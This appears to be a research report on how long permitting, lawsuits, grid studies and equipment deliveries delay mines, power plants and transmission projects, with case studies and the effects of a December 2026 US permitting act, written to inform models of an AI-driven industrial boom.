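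The National Mining Association (2021) gives a much longer estimate of seven to ten years to obtain all the permits for a US mine, compared with about two years in Canada and Australia. *Permitting Reform in the United States* (Chancellor and Anderson) reports that a government working group led by the Interior Department doubted the ten-year figure and considered US permit times consistent with the world average. The estimates from GAO and the industry differ partly because GAO's two years cover one approval, while the industry's figure covers all of them. No public dataset follows large US mines through every permit, so neither figure is a safe average for them.

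The Bureau of Land Management's *Mining Performance Metrics* set a target of less than two years for a mine that needs an environmental impact statement, counted from the day the bureau judges the mining plan complete. The data may improve, because the bureau also intends to record the dates of the preparatory meetings and field studies, but it first has to adapt its database.

That preparation can take longer than the review. South32, an Australian mining company, recently obtained the final Forest Service decision for Hermosa, its zinc and manganese mine in Arizona. According to South32's *Hermosa Federal Review Process*, the formal review began in 2024 and took two years, but the environmental studies and consultation before it took more than a decade. Some newer reviews are shorter because the bureau skips the draft EIS. E&E News' *‘Test case’ for NEPA* describes one such review, for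 a copper mine expansion in Utah.

Agencies could shorten part of the wait with more staff. Chancellor and Anderson report that GAO found both agencies lacked key staff such as archaeologists and biologists, and that poor coordination between agencies could delay a permit by up to three years. The law review article *Playing the Long Game* (2022) argues that the government could speed up mine permits by fixing capacity problems and making requirements clearer, without weakening environmental standards.

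### The Thacker Pass lithium mine

The measured delay for Thacker Pass, in northern Nevada, depends heavily on the starting point. The mine appears in the 2024 study as Lithium Nevada, with a wait of 46 years since its discovery in 1978. Chevron found the lithium while looking for uranium, long before electric cars created a large market for it. The current developer, Lithium Americas, filed its mining plan with the Bureau of Land Management in 2019.

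| Step | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to mining plan | 1978 to 2019 | About 41 |
| Notice of intent to record of decision | January 2020 to January 2021 | 1.0 |
| Remaining wait for main state permits | January 2021 to February 2022 | 1.1 |
| Lawsuit, to the end of the appeal | February 2021 to July 2023 | 2.4 |
| Start of early construction to final investment decision | March 2023 to April 2025 | 2.1 |
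| Main construction, as planned in 2025 | April 2025 to late 2027 | About 2.7 |

The federal review took almost exactly a year, much less time than a typical EIS takes. A rancher sued in February 2021, less than a month after the decision, and conservation groups and tribes brought further claims. The judge refused to stop work while the case continued. In February 2023 she rejected most of the claims and left the approval in force, but told the bureau to check whether the company had valid rights to the land it wanted to cover with waste rock. An appeals court upheld her ruling that July.

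No court order ever stopped the mine, but the lawsuit held up some of its funding. General Motors agreed in January 2023 to invest $650 million, and the first part stayed in escrow until the district court ruled. Early construction began the month after the ruling. By then the mining company had held its main state permits for a year, so the lawsuit may have delayed the mine by up to a year.

Financing took longer. The company closed a federal loan of $2.26 billion in October 2024 and made its final decision to build in April 2025, more than four years after the record of decision. If construction finishes on time, the mine will have taken about eight years from application to completion. Someone building a takeoff model could use this as one case of a mine with a fast federal review, and then estimate how much of the four years between approval and the decision to build would disappear if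 lithium were scarce and money plentiful.

### Resolution, a slower copper mine

The Resolution copper project in Arizona has had far more trouble with its approvals. Its owners discovered the deposit in 1995. Part of the site is Oak Flat, which is sacred to Native American tribes, and federal agencies have paused and rescinded permits.

In 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the transfer of 2,400 acres of federal land to the company. The court lifted the block in March 2026, and the project's final EIS was approved the same month, according to Manalo's 2026 update. The company still needs state permits for air, water and mine waste, and approval of its detailed mining plans. Construction will also take longer than at a typical mine because the ore lies so deep. In April 2025 Manalo thought the mine could open as early as 2030, but a year later an executive of Rio Tinto, one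 of its owners, said the opening could slip to the mid-2030s.

Even so, Resolution could supply copper sooner than an undiscovered deposit. An industrial boom would start with projects like this one, whose exploration is already complete, so a model of the boom's first ten years should count the steps known deposits still have to complete. The 16-year average applies to new discoveries, which would add little metal in that period unless AI greatly shortened exploration and the studies that follow it.

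## Cases in which governments cut the steps

The Resolution copper mine spent more than a decade in federal review, but in May 2025 the Interior Department approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Cases like this show how short an approval can become when a government wants a project quickly. They are weaker evidence of how soon the project will open, because the developer often still has to wait for something else.

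| Case | Usual or earlier duration | Accelerated duration | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, Germany | About 4 years, as planned in 2018 | Under 10 months, from announcement to first gas | December 2022 |
| German onshore wind farms | About 2 years to approval | About 1.5 years to approval | Typically more than 2 years after approval |
| Velvet-Wood uranium mine, Utah | Up to 1 year for the environmental assessment | 11 days | Construction began in November 2025 |
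| Paid federal reviews | Median 2.2 years to the final EIS | 1 year, as a legal limit | Too early to measure |
| TerraPower's reactor, Wyoming | Just under 4 years for an older reactor licence | 1 year 11 months for a construction permit | Planned for about 2030 |

### The gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced on 27 February that the country would build two. The first, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, uses a moored ship that turns the liquid back into gas and pumps it ashore. Workers drove the first pile for the jetty on 5 May, the ship arrived on 15 December, and gas entered the grid on 21 December.

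An earlier plan for the same port is the best guide to how long the project would normally take. In December 2018 the energy company Uniper expected to open a floating terminal there in the second half of 2022, nearly four years later. It shelved the plan in 2020 because too few gas traders wanted to book capacity. The 2022 project took roughly a quarter of the time Uniper had planned, though it could build on Uniper's earlier work.

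Germany's parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act in May 2022. It let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if the assessment would delay a project needed to prevent a gas shortage. The public had two weeks to inspect the plans and object. Crews could start building before the final permits were issued. Lawsuits went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, with no further appeal, and did not automatically halt construction.

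The law only partly explains the speed. The ship, built in 2018, was available for charter, so nobody had to wait for a shipyard to build one. Builders could extend an existing jetty for chemical tankers at Wilhelmshaven, and the new pipeline to the gas grid was only 26 km long. The federal government also took on the commercial risk that had stopped Uniper in 2020.

A second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven had the same legal privileges. The government planned to open it in the winter of 2023–24, but it opened in 2025. By then the gas shortage had eased, and so had the pressure to finish quickly.

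For a takeoff model, ten months is a reasonable lower limit for a project that a government treats as an emergency and that can use existing equipment. It would be far too short for a project that needs a new transformer or a custom-built reactor. xAI also used existing equipment in Memphis, where it installed portable turbines.

### German wind farms

A single emergency project can get the attention of a whole government, which thousands of wind turbines can't. Germany's reforms of 2022 and 2023 are therefore better evidence about ordinary projects. They made four main changes:

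- Renewable energy became a matter of "overriding public interest", which gives it extra weight when an authority balances it against, for example, the protection of a landscape.
- National rules listed the bird species most at risk from turbines and set standard distances from their nests, replacing rules that differed between states.
- The states had to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind power by 2032.
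- From March 2023, projects in zones that had already had a strategic environmental assessment could skip their own environmental impact assessment. This rule came from a temporary European emergency regulation and ended for new applications in mid-2025.

The average time from application to approval fell from about two years in 2022 and 2023 to about a year and a half in the first half of 2025. Authorities were still deciding old applications in 2025, so new ones may have moved faster than the average.

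The amount of approved capacity changed far more. The figures below are rounded.

| Onshore wind in Germany | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly approved (GW) | 4 | 7.5 | 14 | 21 |
| Newly opened (GW) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Approvals rose about fivefold in three years, while the wait for approval fell by only a quarter. More land and better prospects of approval brought in more applications, and the authorities processed them without a longer average wait. A model that tracked only waiting times would miss most of what the reforms achieved.

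Openings only doubled, partly because a German wind farm typically opens more than two years after approval. Most of the capacity approved in 2024 therefore could not have opened by the end of 2025. After approval, a developer has to win a contract at auction, order turbines, get permits to move the blades by road, and connect to the grid. Openings over the next few years will show whether 14 to 21 GW a year can get through those steps.

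### The Interior Department's emergency procedures

In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for energy and mineral projects on federal land, based on the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January. The department aims to complete an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an environmental impact statement in about 28 days, compared with legal limits of one year and two years. The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium, other critical minerals, geothermal energy and hydropower, and developers have to request them.

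The first project to use it was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah owned by Anfield Energy. The department announced the review on 12 May 2025 and approved the mine 11 days later, on 23 May. The case was easy because Anfield planned to reopen an underground mine that had operated decades earlier, and the work would disturb only about three acres of new land. The company had also prepared its mining plan before the review began.

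Anfield broke ground in November 2025, more than five months after the federal approval. It also needed to restart its Shootaring Canyon mill, which last processed ore in 1982 and requires state approval. The emergency procedure saved less than 12 months, even if an ordinary assessment would have taken the full year that the law allows, and the date of the mine's first income could still depend on the mill.

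The department also used the procedures for geothermal projects in Nevada and for a rail terminal in Utah that loads crude oil. Its announcements record only approvals, so they can't show how much sooner any of these projects will operate.

These cases suggest that agency staff can write up a small, well-prepared project in two weeks if they put other work aside. They don't show that staff could do so for every project at once. They also provide little evidence about large new mines or power lines, where wildlife surveys alone can take several seasons.

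### Paying for a faster review

The emergency procedures depend on the president's priorities, but since July 2025 any developer can pay for a deadline. ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option* reports that Senator Shelley Moore Capito proposed the option in June as part of a budget bill. Under the enacted version, the developer pays 125% of the review's cost, and the agency must finish an assessment within 180 days of the payment or an EIS within a year of the notice of intent.

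The one-year deadline for a paid environmental impact statement (EIS) is less than half the 2024 median of 2.2 years, but agencies have missed such deadlines before. A paid EIS that began in late 2025 would not reach its deadline until late 2026, so there has been little time to measure results, and it is too early to tell whether the projects open sooner.

The fee gives agencies money for more staff or contractors, which should shorten the wait if understaffing causes it. It does not remove any step or protect the finished review from a lawsuit. For a data centre developer losing millions of dollars a day, the fee is trivial. But if an industrial boom led most developers to pay it, agencies would have to hire enough specialists to give all of them priority.

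### Nuclear licences

The draft environmental impact statement for TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, came out early, and the plant now has its construction permit. The table compares the plant with Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, one of the few large conventional reactors that the United States has finished in recent decades.

| | Vogtle Unit 3 | Kemmerer Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | March 2008 | March 2024 |
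| Approval | February 2012 | March 2026 |
| What the approval allows | Construction and, after final checks, operation | Construction only |
| Time from application to approval | 3 years 10 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | Planned for about 2030 |

Kemmerer's approval took half as long as Vogtle's, but it covers only construction. TerraPower chose the older two-step route and needs a separate operating licence before it can start the reactor, whereas Vogtle's combined licence covered both construction and operation. On the other hand, the Vogtle figure excludes an earlier site permit, for which the owner applied in 2006. Measured from that application, Vogtle's approvals took five and a half years.

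The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to spend 27 months on the technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer application and took about 18. It still completed the safety evaluation and the environmental impact statement. TerraPower had discussed the design with the commission for years before applying, so the staff already knew many of the difficult questions. The design also keeps the reactor separate from the turbines and heat storage, which leaves less for the commission to review. In May 2025 an executive order told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which added political pressure.

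A repeat application can be faster still. Kairos Power received a construction permit for its Hermes test reactor in Tennessee in December 2023, 26 months after applying. The permit for Hermes 2, a similar plant next door, took 16 months because the commission could reuse much of its earlier work. Test reactors are smaller than commercial ones, but a takeoff model could reasonably assume that the tenth copy of a reactor needs much less review than the first.

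Licensing accounts for only part of the time it takes to open a nuclear plant. Vogtle Unit 3 opened more than 11 years after receiving its licence, mostly because of construction problems. TerraPower began building the non-nuclear parts of its plant in June 2024, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still reviewing its application. The company had planned to open in 2028, but in 2022 it postponed the opening by at least two years because Russia was the only commercial supplier of its fuel, a problem that an earlier permit would not have solved.

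### The permitting act of December 2026

All of these accelerations apply to selected projects or sectors, whereas the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act changes the general rules. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 in November 2026, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. It became law on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

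Many of the available summaries describe the bill as senators introduced it in September, so some details may differ in the final act.

**Review deadlines.** The two-year and one-year limits set in 2023 let agencies grant themselves extensions. Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, describes its new deadlines as stringent and enforceable, as does ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary from a conservative clean energy group that supported the bill. According to TeenCivics, an educational website for teenagers, the bill sets a one-year permit deadline for more than 40 types of energy project and gives a right to sue over delays. The website's summary is brief, so a modeler should check the one-year figure against the final text before using it.

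According to Joule Post, the act also shortens consultations on endangered species and ties them to the NEPA deadlines. It gives states nine months to decide whether certain gas and transmission projects meet water quality standards, and requires clear and convincing evidence for a refusal.

Agencies may also spend less time arguing about which kind of review a project needs. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the bill as introduced, the lead agency's choice binds the others.

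The act sets a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits, ends vacatur for flawed environmental reviews, and stops courts from issuing a preliminary injunction based only on a possible NEPA violation. According to Joule Post, the 150-day limit applies to every suit filed since 3 December. If courts read it that way, opponents of a project approved in early 2025 have already lost their chance to sue. The act also limits suits to people who commented, but only where the comment period falls after the signing.

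NEPA suits now start in the federal appeals court for the project's region, which removes the district court stage. That stage usually took about a year for the solar and wind projects in the Resources for the Future study. The change could save less time if appeals courts become busier. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers doubt the change will guarantee faster results.

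**Transmission.** FERC has "backstop authority" to approve some interstate power lines when a state refuses or fails to act. Before the act, it could use this authority only in corridors that the energy department had designated as nationally important. The act removes that restriction, according to a law firm's briefing, Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). The act also requires regional grid operators to plan new lines and power plant connections together at least every two years. The Southwest Power Pool's reform has a similar aim.

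### Arguments for and against the act

Supporters and critics mostly agree that the act will speed up approvals, but they disagree about which projects will benefit and what protection the public will lose.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the act's four sponsors, wanted it to produce more renewable energy projects, which President Trump has been reluctant to support. The administration claims the act will unlock $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects the two sides to disagree about where that money goes. Heatmap News' *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump's Desk* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Harder, a Democrat, who expects clean energy to win if every source faces the same rules. At least 46 House Democrats voted for the bill. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries opposed it, arguing that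 it weakened environmental laws and tribal sovereignty and would not stop the president from obstructing renewable projects.

The sponsors tried to address such obstruction with "project certainty" provisions, which make it harder for the government to change or withdraw a permit. Bookbinder considers these the most dangerous part of the bill. He thinks the government could never tighten a permit's terms, even if circumstances changed, and would find it nearly impossible to enforce them. He still thinks the bill improves transmission policy and makes renewable energy easier to permit.

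Earthjustice's *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) argues that NEPA becomes almost impossible to enforce if courts cannot stop a project. An agency could publish a poor review, lose in court and correct it after the plant is running. This is a strong objection to the act as environmental policy, but it is also a reason to expect the act to shorten construction times. Reviews could also become shorter if Bagley is right about the burden of guarding against lawsuits.

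Whether agencies have enough staff is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must provide more money for agency staff for the reform to succeed. Some of the same experts will also have to spend time rewriting their agencies' procedures by June 2027.

### Which delays the act can shorten

Some of the figures used to promote the act exaggerate how much time it can save. Joule Post cites a White House average of 4.5 years for the review of an energy project, but that figure matches the mean for all EISs finished in 2010–2018. It also treats the Breakthrough Institute's 3.9 years as the delay that lawsuits cause, but that is the time from the review to the end of the appeal, and many developers keep building during that period.

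Joule Post's third figure comes from Resources for the Future, which found that projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to reach operation, while the others took 38. This 15-month gap conflicts with the institute's averages of 41.2 and 40.9 months. Since the institute has amended its findings on timelines, neither comparison is reliable enough to use as the time the act is expected to save.

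The table lists the measured durations that the act could change and several that it probably won't.

| Delay | Measured duration | Likely effect of the act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to record of decision | Median 2.5 years | Shorter if agencies meet the deadlines |
| Approval to final ruling, energy projects with a NEPA lawsuit | Median 3 years | Shorter, and less likely to stop construction |
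| State approval of long interstate lines | 12 years for Grain Belt Express | Shorter where FERC can take over |
| Grid connection request to agreement | Median over 3 years | Possibly shorter, through joint planning |
| Grid connection agreement to operation | Median 35 months | Small, except where federal permits cause the delay |
| Air permit for a chip factory | 12 to 18 months for some large projects | Probably small, because state or local agencies usually issue it |
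| Reactor construction | Over 11 years for Vogtle Unit 3 | None |

The act's effect on lawsuits also depends on which law opponents sue under. The Mountain Valley Pipeline lost several approvals under laws other than NEPA. The act limits some suits under those laws too, but it doesn't prevent suits under state law, such as the one that delayed the Casa Diablo IV geothermal project by about seven years.

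In the invented Nevada example, suppose the act cuts the environmental review from three years to two, and lenders stop waiting for the court. The chain of steps that includes the review then takes four years instead of seven. The plant still takes eight years to open: one year for site work, four for the grid studies, two for the transformer and one for construction.

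## Which delays can be shortened and which must follow one another

The Nevada plant opens no sooner under the December act because other steps take longer than the review and the lawsuit. A modeler therefore needs to know whether anyone can shorten each delay and which other steps must wait for it. The table sorts the delays from the earlier cases by cause and adds current delivery times for equipment.

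| Cause | Known duration | What could shorten it | Apparent minimum | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | Over 2 years before the review began for 12 of 21 solar projects, partly for other reasons | More staff, AI help, fewer speculative applications | Days, for a project with priority | Yes |
| Analysis and drafting | Mean of 2 years 8 months from notice of intent to draft EIS, including surveys and waits | AI tools, reuse of earlier reviews | 11 days for a small mine, 1 year for a large one | Yes, with grid studies |
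| Fixed legal periods | 30 days from final EIS to decision under the old rules, 150 days to file a suit under the new ones | A change of law | 2 weeks for objections to German gas terminals | Often |
| Field surveys | Not measured separately | An earlier start, reuse of old data | About 1 year if a species has to be followed through every season | Yes, with design and grid studies |
| Disagreement among authorities or owners | 12 years for Grain Belt Express to get four states' approval | A single deciding authority, earlier consultation | 6 months, for Indiana's approval of the same line | Rarely, because the route or design may change |
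| Court time | Median of 3 years from approval to final ruling for energy projects with a NEPA lawsuit | Fewer court stages | 14 months, for a case that began in an appeals court | Yes, if no court stops work and lenders don't wait |
| Equipment delivery | About 2.5 years for a large transformer, 3 to 6 years for a large gas turbine | More factories, used equipment | About 1 year for a transformer, 2 years for a large turbine | Yes, if the company orders early |
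| Construction | 6 to 15 months for a data centre, 2.3 years for a mine | Robots, more crews, repeated designs | 4 months, for xAI's first cluster in an existing building | Partly |

The apparent minimum is the shortest duration in the evidence, not a physical limit. Most of these minimums come from single projects that got special attention, so an agency or factory could not necessarily match them for hundreds of projects at once. The rows can't be added up, because one recorded duration often has several causes. For example, the four years of SunZia's first environmental review included surveys, drafting, public comment and much of the dispute with the military.

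Some steps have a fixed order. Crews can't install a turbine before it arrives, and biologists can't report on a nesting season before it happens. The law sets the order of other steps. SunZia's owner, for example, could not start building until it had every other permission. A legislature can change such rules, as Germany's did when it let crews at Wilhelmshaven start work before the final permits were issued.

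Many other steps follow one another only because companies and lenders don't want to risk their money. A company could order a turbine before it has a permit, but it might lose its deposit if the agency denies the permit. Lenders could release money during a lawsuit. The more a month of delay costs, the more of these risks companies will take, as xAI did in Memphis. In an industrial boom, steps would probably overlap more than they have in the past.

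### Delivery times for gas turbines and transformers

A company that orders a large gas turbine today will probably wait longer for it than for a typical EIS. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 and that its backlog had grown by 16 GW in three months. Mitsubishi Power was signing contracts for 2031 to 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A Mitsubishi Power executive said that delivery took two years just after the pandemic and now takes five or more.

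Siemens Energy, the third large manufacturer, quotes a shorter wait of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). New customers may not get a turbine that soon. S&P Global had already reported that the company was booked out until its 2028 fiscal year and that its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie gives a lead time of six years in *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*.

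Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, estimates that new orders for smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, compared with more than five years for large ones. A data centre developer can therefore shorten the wait by ordering several small turbines instead of one large one. Customers who received turbines in 2026 were quoted shorter waits when they ordered.

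The wait for gas turbines could get longer. Noble counts 100 GW of turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, up from 58 GW in 2024, while Wood Mackenzie estimates that factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year. At those rates, the backlog would grow by 30 to 40 GW a year and the wait by about six months a year. Manufacturers are expanding to prevent this. GE Vernova planned to raise output from about 50 large turbines a year to 70 or 80 by late 2026, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity by 2028. But demand may stay high through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

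The supply of single-crystal blades for the hottest section of the turbine is the hardest to expand. Wood Mackenzie notes that only a handful of companies can make them at scale. Noble warns that adding suppliers too quickly could cause problems with the parts' quality and lifespan. AI and robots might help build a new foundry quickly, but customers would still want evidence that its blades survive years of heat.

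Transformers are also slow to arrive. The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage to that of the grid, in the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 years for transformers, and pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

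Much of this time is probably spent waiting for a factory slot. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes a broker, Patrick Tarver, who says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the first drawings. Tarver blames the long waits on utilities that buy only from familiar manufacturers. He earns a commission on each sale, and the magazine notes that his claim is hard to check. But the 50-week average in 2021 also suggests that a factory with free capacity can deliver in about a year.

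Hitachi is building a large transformer plant in Virginia, due in 2028. *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) forecasts that the US shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because renewable energy is losing government support. An AI-driven boom would invalidate that forecast. The United States imports roughly 80% of its large power transformers, so speeding up its own factories would not be enough to end the shortage soon.

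### A large gas plant, with and without the review

Suppose a company wants to build a 500 MW gas plant. Part of the site is wetland, so the project needs a federal permit and an EIS. The durations below for site work and construction are assumptions, and the rest come from the earlier sections and the delivery times above.

| Step | Starts after | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice and surveys | – | 1 |
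| Environmental review, to record of decision | Site choice | 2.5 |
| Lawsuit, to final ruling | Record of decision | 3 |
| Grid studies, to interconnection agreement | Site choice | 3.5 |
| Turbine delivery | Order | 5 |
| Transformer delivery | Interconnection agreement | 2.5 |
| Foundations and buildings | Interconnection agreement and record of decision, plus the final ruling if lenders wait for it | 1 |
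| Installation and testing | Foundations and both deliveries | 1 |

If the steps run one after another, they take 19.5 years, or 14 without the review and the lawsuit. On that assumption, abolishing the review would save 5.5 years.

Shortening the review or the lawsuit saves no time if both overlap with the grid studies and the wait for the turbine. If the company orders its turbine after signing the interconnection agreement, the plant opens after 10.5 years: one for the site, 3.5 for the grid studies, five for the turbine and one for installation. The review ends a year before the company orders the turbine, and the lawsuit ends while the company is waiting for delivery.

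The next table shows the total time to opening as the company and others remove delays one by one. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column assumes that a project without a review faces no lawsuit, though opponents could still sue under other laws.

| Change | Review and lawsuit (years) | Review, no lawsuit (years) | No review (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: turbine ordered after the interconnection agreement | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
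| Turbine ordered right after site choice | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Grid studies take 1 year | 8.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Turbine takes 2 years and transformer 1 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Ordering the turbine early saves two years or more. If there is no lawsuit, the opening date then depends on the transformer, because the company orders it only after the grid studies are done. Faster grid studies bring the opening forward by another year, at which point the turbine is the last item to arrive.

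The last row, with delivery times like those of about 2021, is the only one in which the review alone delays the plant, by 1.5 years. Reforming grid connections and investing in factories would therefore make the environmental review matter more.

The lawsuit column assumes that lenders wait for the final ruling. Most large projects face no lawsuit, and under the December act a project no longer loses its approval because of a flawed review, so the middle column is probably the better guide for new projects.

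These totals are longer than most measured ones. Plants of more than 200 MW that opened from 2010 to 2024 took a median of 56 months (about 4.7 years) from connection request to operation, whereas the gas plant in the second row takes seven years. Equipment arrived sooner when the older plants were built, and many of them joined shorter queues. The measured plants also include solar and wind farms, which don't need gas turbines.

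### Avoiding double counting

A modeler could replace the later steps with a single figure, the 35 months that Rand and colleagues found between the interconnection agreement and operation for plants that opened in 2024. That period already includes any permitting, purchasing and construction left after the agreement. Developers may also still be arranging some of the agreements with landowners, power buyers and lenders that the American Public Power Association says projects need besides a grid connection.

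Suppose the modeler allows 3.5 years for the grid studies and another 35 months to reach operation. This total of 6.4 years already covers everything from the connection request to the opening. Adding 2.5 years for the environmental review, 2.5 for the transformer and two for construction would count those steps twice and raise the total to 13.4 years.

The 35 months need some correction for slower deliveries. If a turbine now takes five years to arrive and the plants in the data waited two, the modeler should add at most three years, because the 35 months already include the first two. The addition should be smaller if the company orders the turbine before it signs the agreement.

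Using published averages of project delays can also lead to double counting. Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026) reports an average delay of 19 months for 59 GW of clean energy projects. The American Clean Power Association, the trade group behind the figure, attributes the delays to grid connections, supply problems and regulation. A model that already includes delays from those causes shouldn't add the 19 months.

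### The dispute over environmental review

Advocates of permitting reform often treat environmental review as the main obstacle to construction, while their opponents use many of the same figures to argue that other things delay projects for longer.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* summarises a review of more than 40 papers and reports. The group, which supports strong regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report in which factors outside the NEPA process caused delays between 68% and 84% of the time, depending on the agency. It also cites a study of Forest Service projects in which processing the review took about a fifth of the planned implementation time.

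Neither figure settles the question for power plants. The first counts how often people named each cause, not how many months each one added. The second covers forest projects, some of which need years of fieldwork. A step's share of the total time also doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish without it. In the second row of the gas plant table, the review takes almost a third of the eight years, but removing it saves no time. Removing a shorter step can save more if everything else has to wait for it.

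An article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, reports that 11 of 24 solar projects and six of 14 wind projects took more than four years to open after the record of decision. These projects had already finished their review, so a faster review would not have shortened the wait. Lawsuits, financing and probably grid connections caused some of the delays. Similarly, California transmission projects without a state permit opened about as late as those with one.

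Reformers reply that averages hide the cases developers fear most. The Institute for Progress's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024) describes Cape Wind, a 468 MW offshore wind farm planned for Massachusetts. Permitting lasted from 2001 to 2009, and opponents then kept the project in court for six more years. The developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but by 2015 investors had given up and utilities had cancelled their contracts to buy the power. The developer lost $100 million. A company that knows of such cases may never propose a project that needs a federal review, and the institute calls these missing projects an "invisible graveyard".

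The gas plant example supports part of this argument. If the company orders its turbine early and faces no lawsuit, the review delays the plant's opening only if it takes more than five years. A typical review is much shorter, but a quarter of those that agencies finished in 2010–2018 took more than six years. So reviews might delay a large minority of projects by a year or more, even if they don't delay most. A developer can't know in advance whether the review will delay its project.

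The argument about missing projects is harder to test because nobody can count them. The institute lists ten projects that died or suffered long delays in the NEPA process, but a referendum and rival power companies were the main obstacles to one of them, the New England Clean Energy Connect line. The institute has better evidence that reviews also hold back agencies. In 2011 a court ruled that the Department of Energy needed an EIS just to designate a corridor for new power lines. The department dropped the designations, and FERC could not use its power to approve lines there, a loss that doesn't appear in any dataset of project durations.

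Long reviews can also create more work. The review of New York's plan to replace the Tappan Zee Bridge took so long that some of the analysis was out of date before it was finished, and staff had to redo it. The draft environmental impact statement took about a decade and ran to 10,000 pages.

On the available evidence, the Center for Progressive Reform and Resources for the Future are closer to the truth about typical energy projects today. The reformers have a better case about the slowest projects, and it would grow stronger in a boom that sped up equipment deliveries and grid connections. In a takeoff model that removes every other delay but keeps today's reviews, those reviews would become the main obstacle.

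### What AI tools have saved so far

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) develops AI tools for federal permitting through its PermitAI programme. Its DraftNEPABench test measures how well language models and AI agents draft sections of an environmental impact statement. According to slides from the U.S. Department of Energy, AI could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the time needed to draft a section. The lead researcher called the results promising but said the systems still needed human oversight (PNNL, 2026).

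Over the whole review, a 15% saving in writing time would come to less than five months, even if staff had spent the entire average of two years and eight months before the draft EIS on writing. The real saving would be smaller, because staff also had to survey the site and wait for other agencies. Newer models are stronger than those in the test and can probably save more of the writing time, but a missing bird survey would still delay the draft.

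A review that is drafted faster must still hold up in court. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center reports that PermitAI does not track whether past reviews were litigated or found legally inadequate. It also doesn't check whether a project complies with all the relevant environmental laws. An agency using it to find passages to reuse could copy one that a judge had already rejected. It should be possible to add the litigation history, since researchers have already collected more than 1,400 NEPA cases.

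AI tools have saved much more time in grid studies. MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, uses a program called SUGAR to simulate how new plants would affect its network. The program automates engineering calculations and doesn't depend on a language model. In slides for ESIG, an association of grid specialists, MISO reported that automation cut the early phase of its studies from months to days. SUGAR found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software identified. RTO Insider's *MISO* (2025) reports that MISO concluded the program was an effective alternative to its earlier simulations.

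Enverus' *Accelerate Interconnection*, a sales page for SUGAR, reports a larger speedup, with the program reproducing in about ten days a manual study that took nearly two years. The ten days are computing time, whereas the manual study included waiting for data and repeating work after withdrawals. The comparison therefore shows how fast the calculations can be, but not how soon a developer could sign an agreement.

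MISO already had the faster software, but the groups of projects in its queue kept falling further behind in the first half of 2026. After the simulation, engineers still have to design and check the upgrades, and developers can suggest alternatives before they decide whether to stay in the queue. Software can quickly redo the calculations after a withdrawal, but it doesn't help a developer's board raise the money or become confident enough to decide sooner.

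The Southwest Power Pool's fast track is a better guide to how short the whole process can be. The operator issued the first agreements less than eight months after applications closed, though for only 36 selected projects. If AI tools let operators handle the ordinary queue at that pace, grid studies could realistically take about a year.

In the gas plant example, suppose AI helps cut both the grid studies and the environmental review to one year, and nobody sues. With a large turbine ordered early, the plant still takes seven years to open. If the company uses small turbines, which arrive within three years, the plant opens in 5.5 years, and the transformer's delivery determines that date. To open sooner, the company would have to order a transformer before the grid studies were finished and risk getting one that didn't fit.

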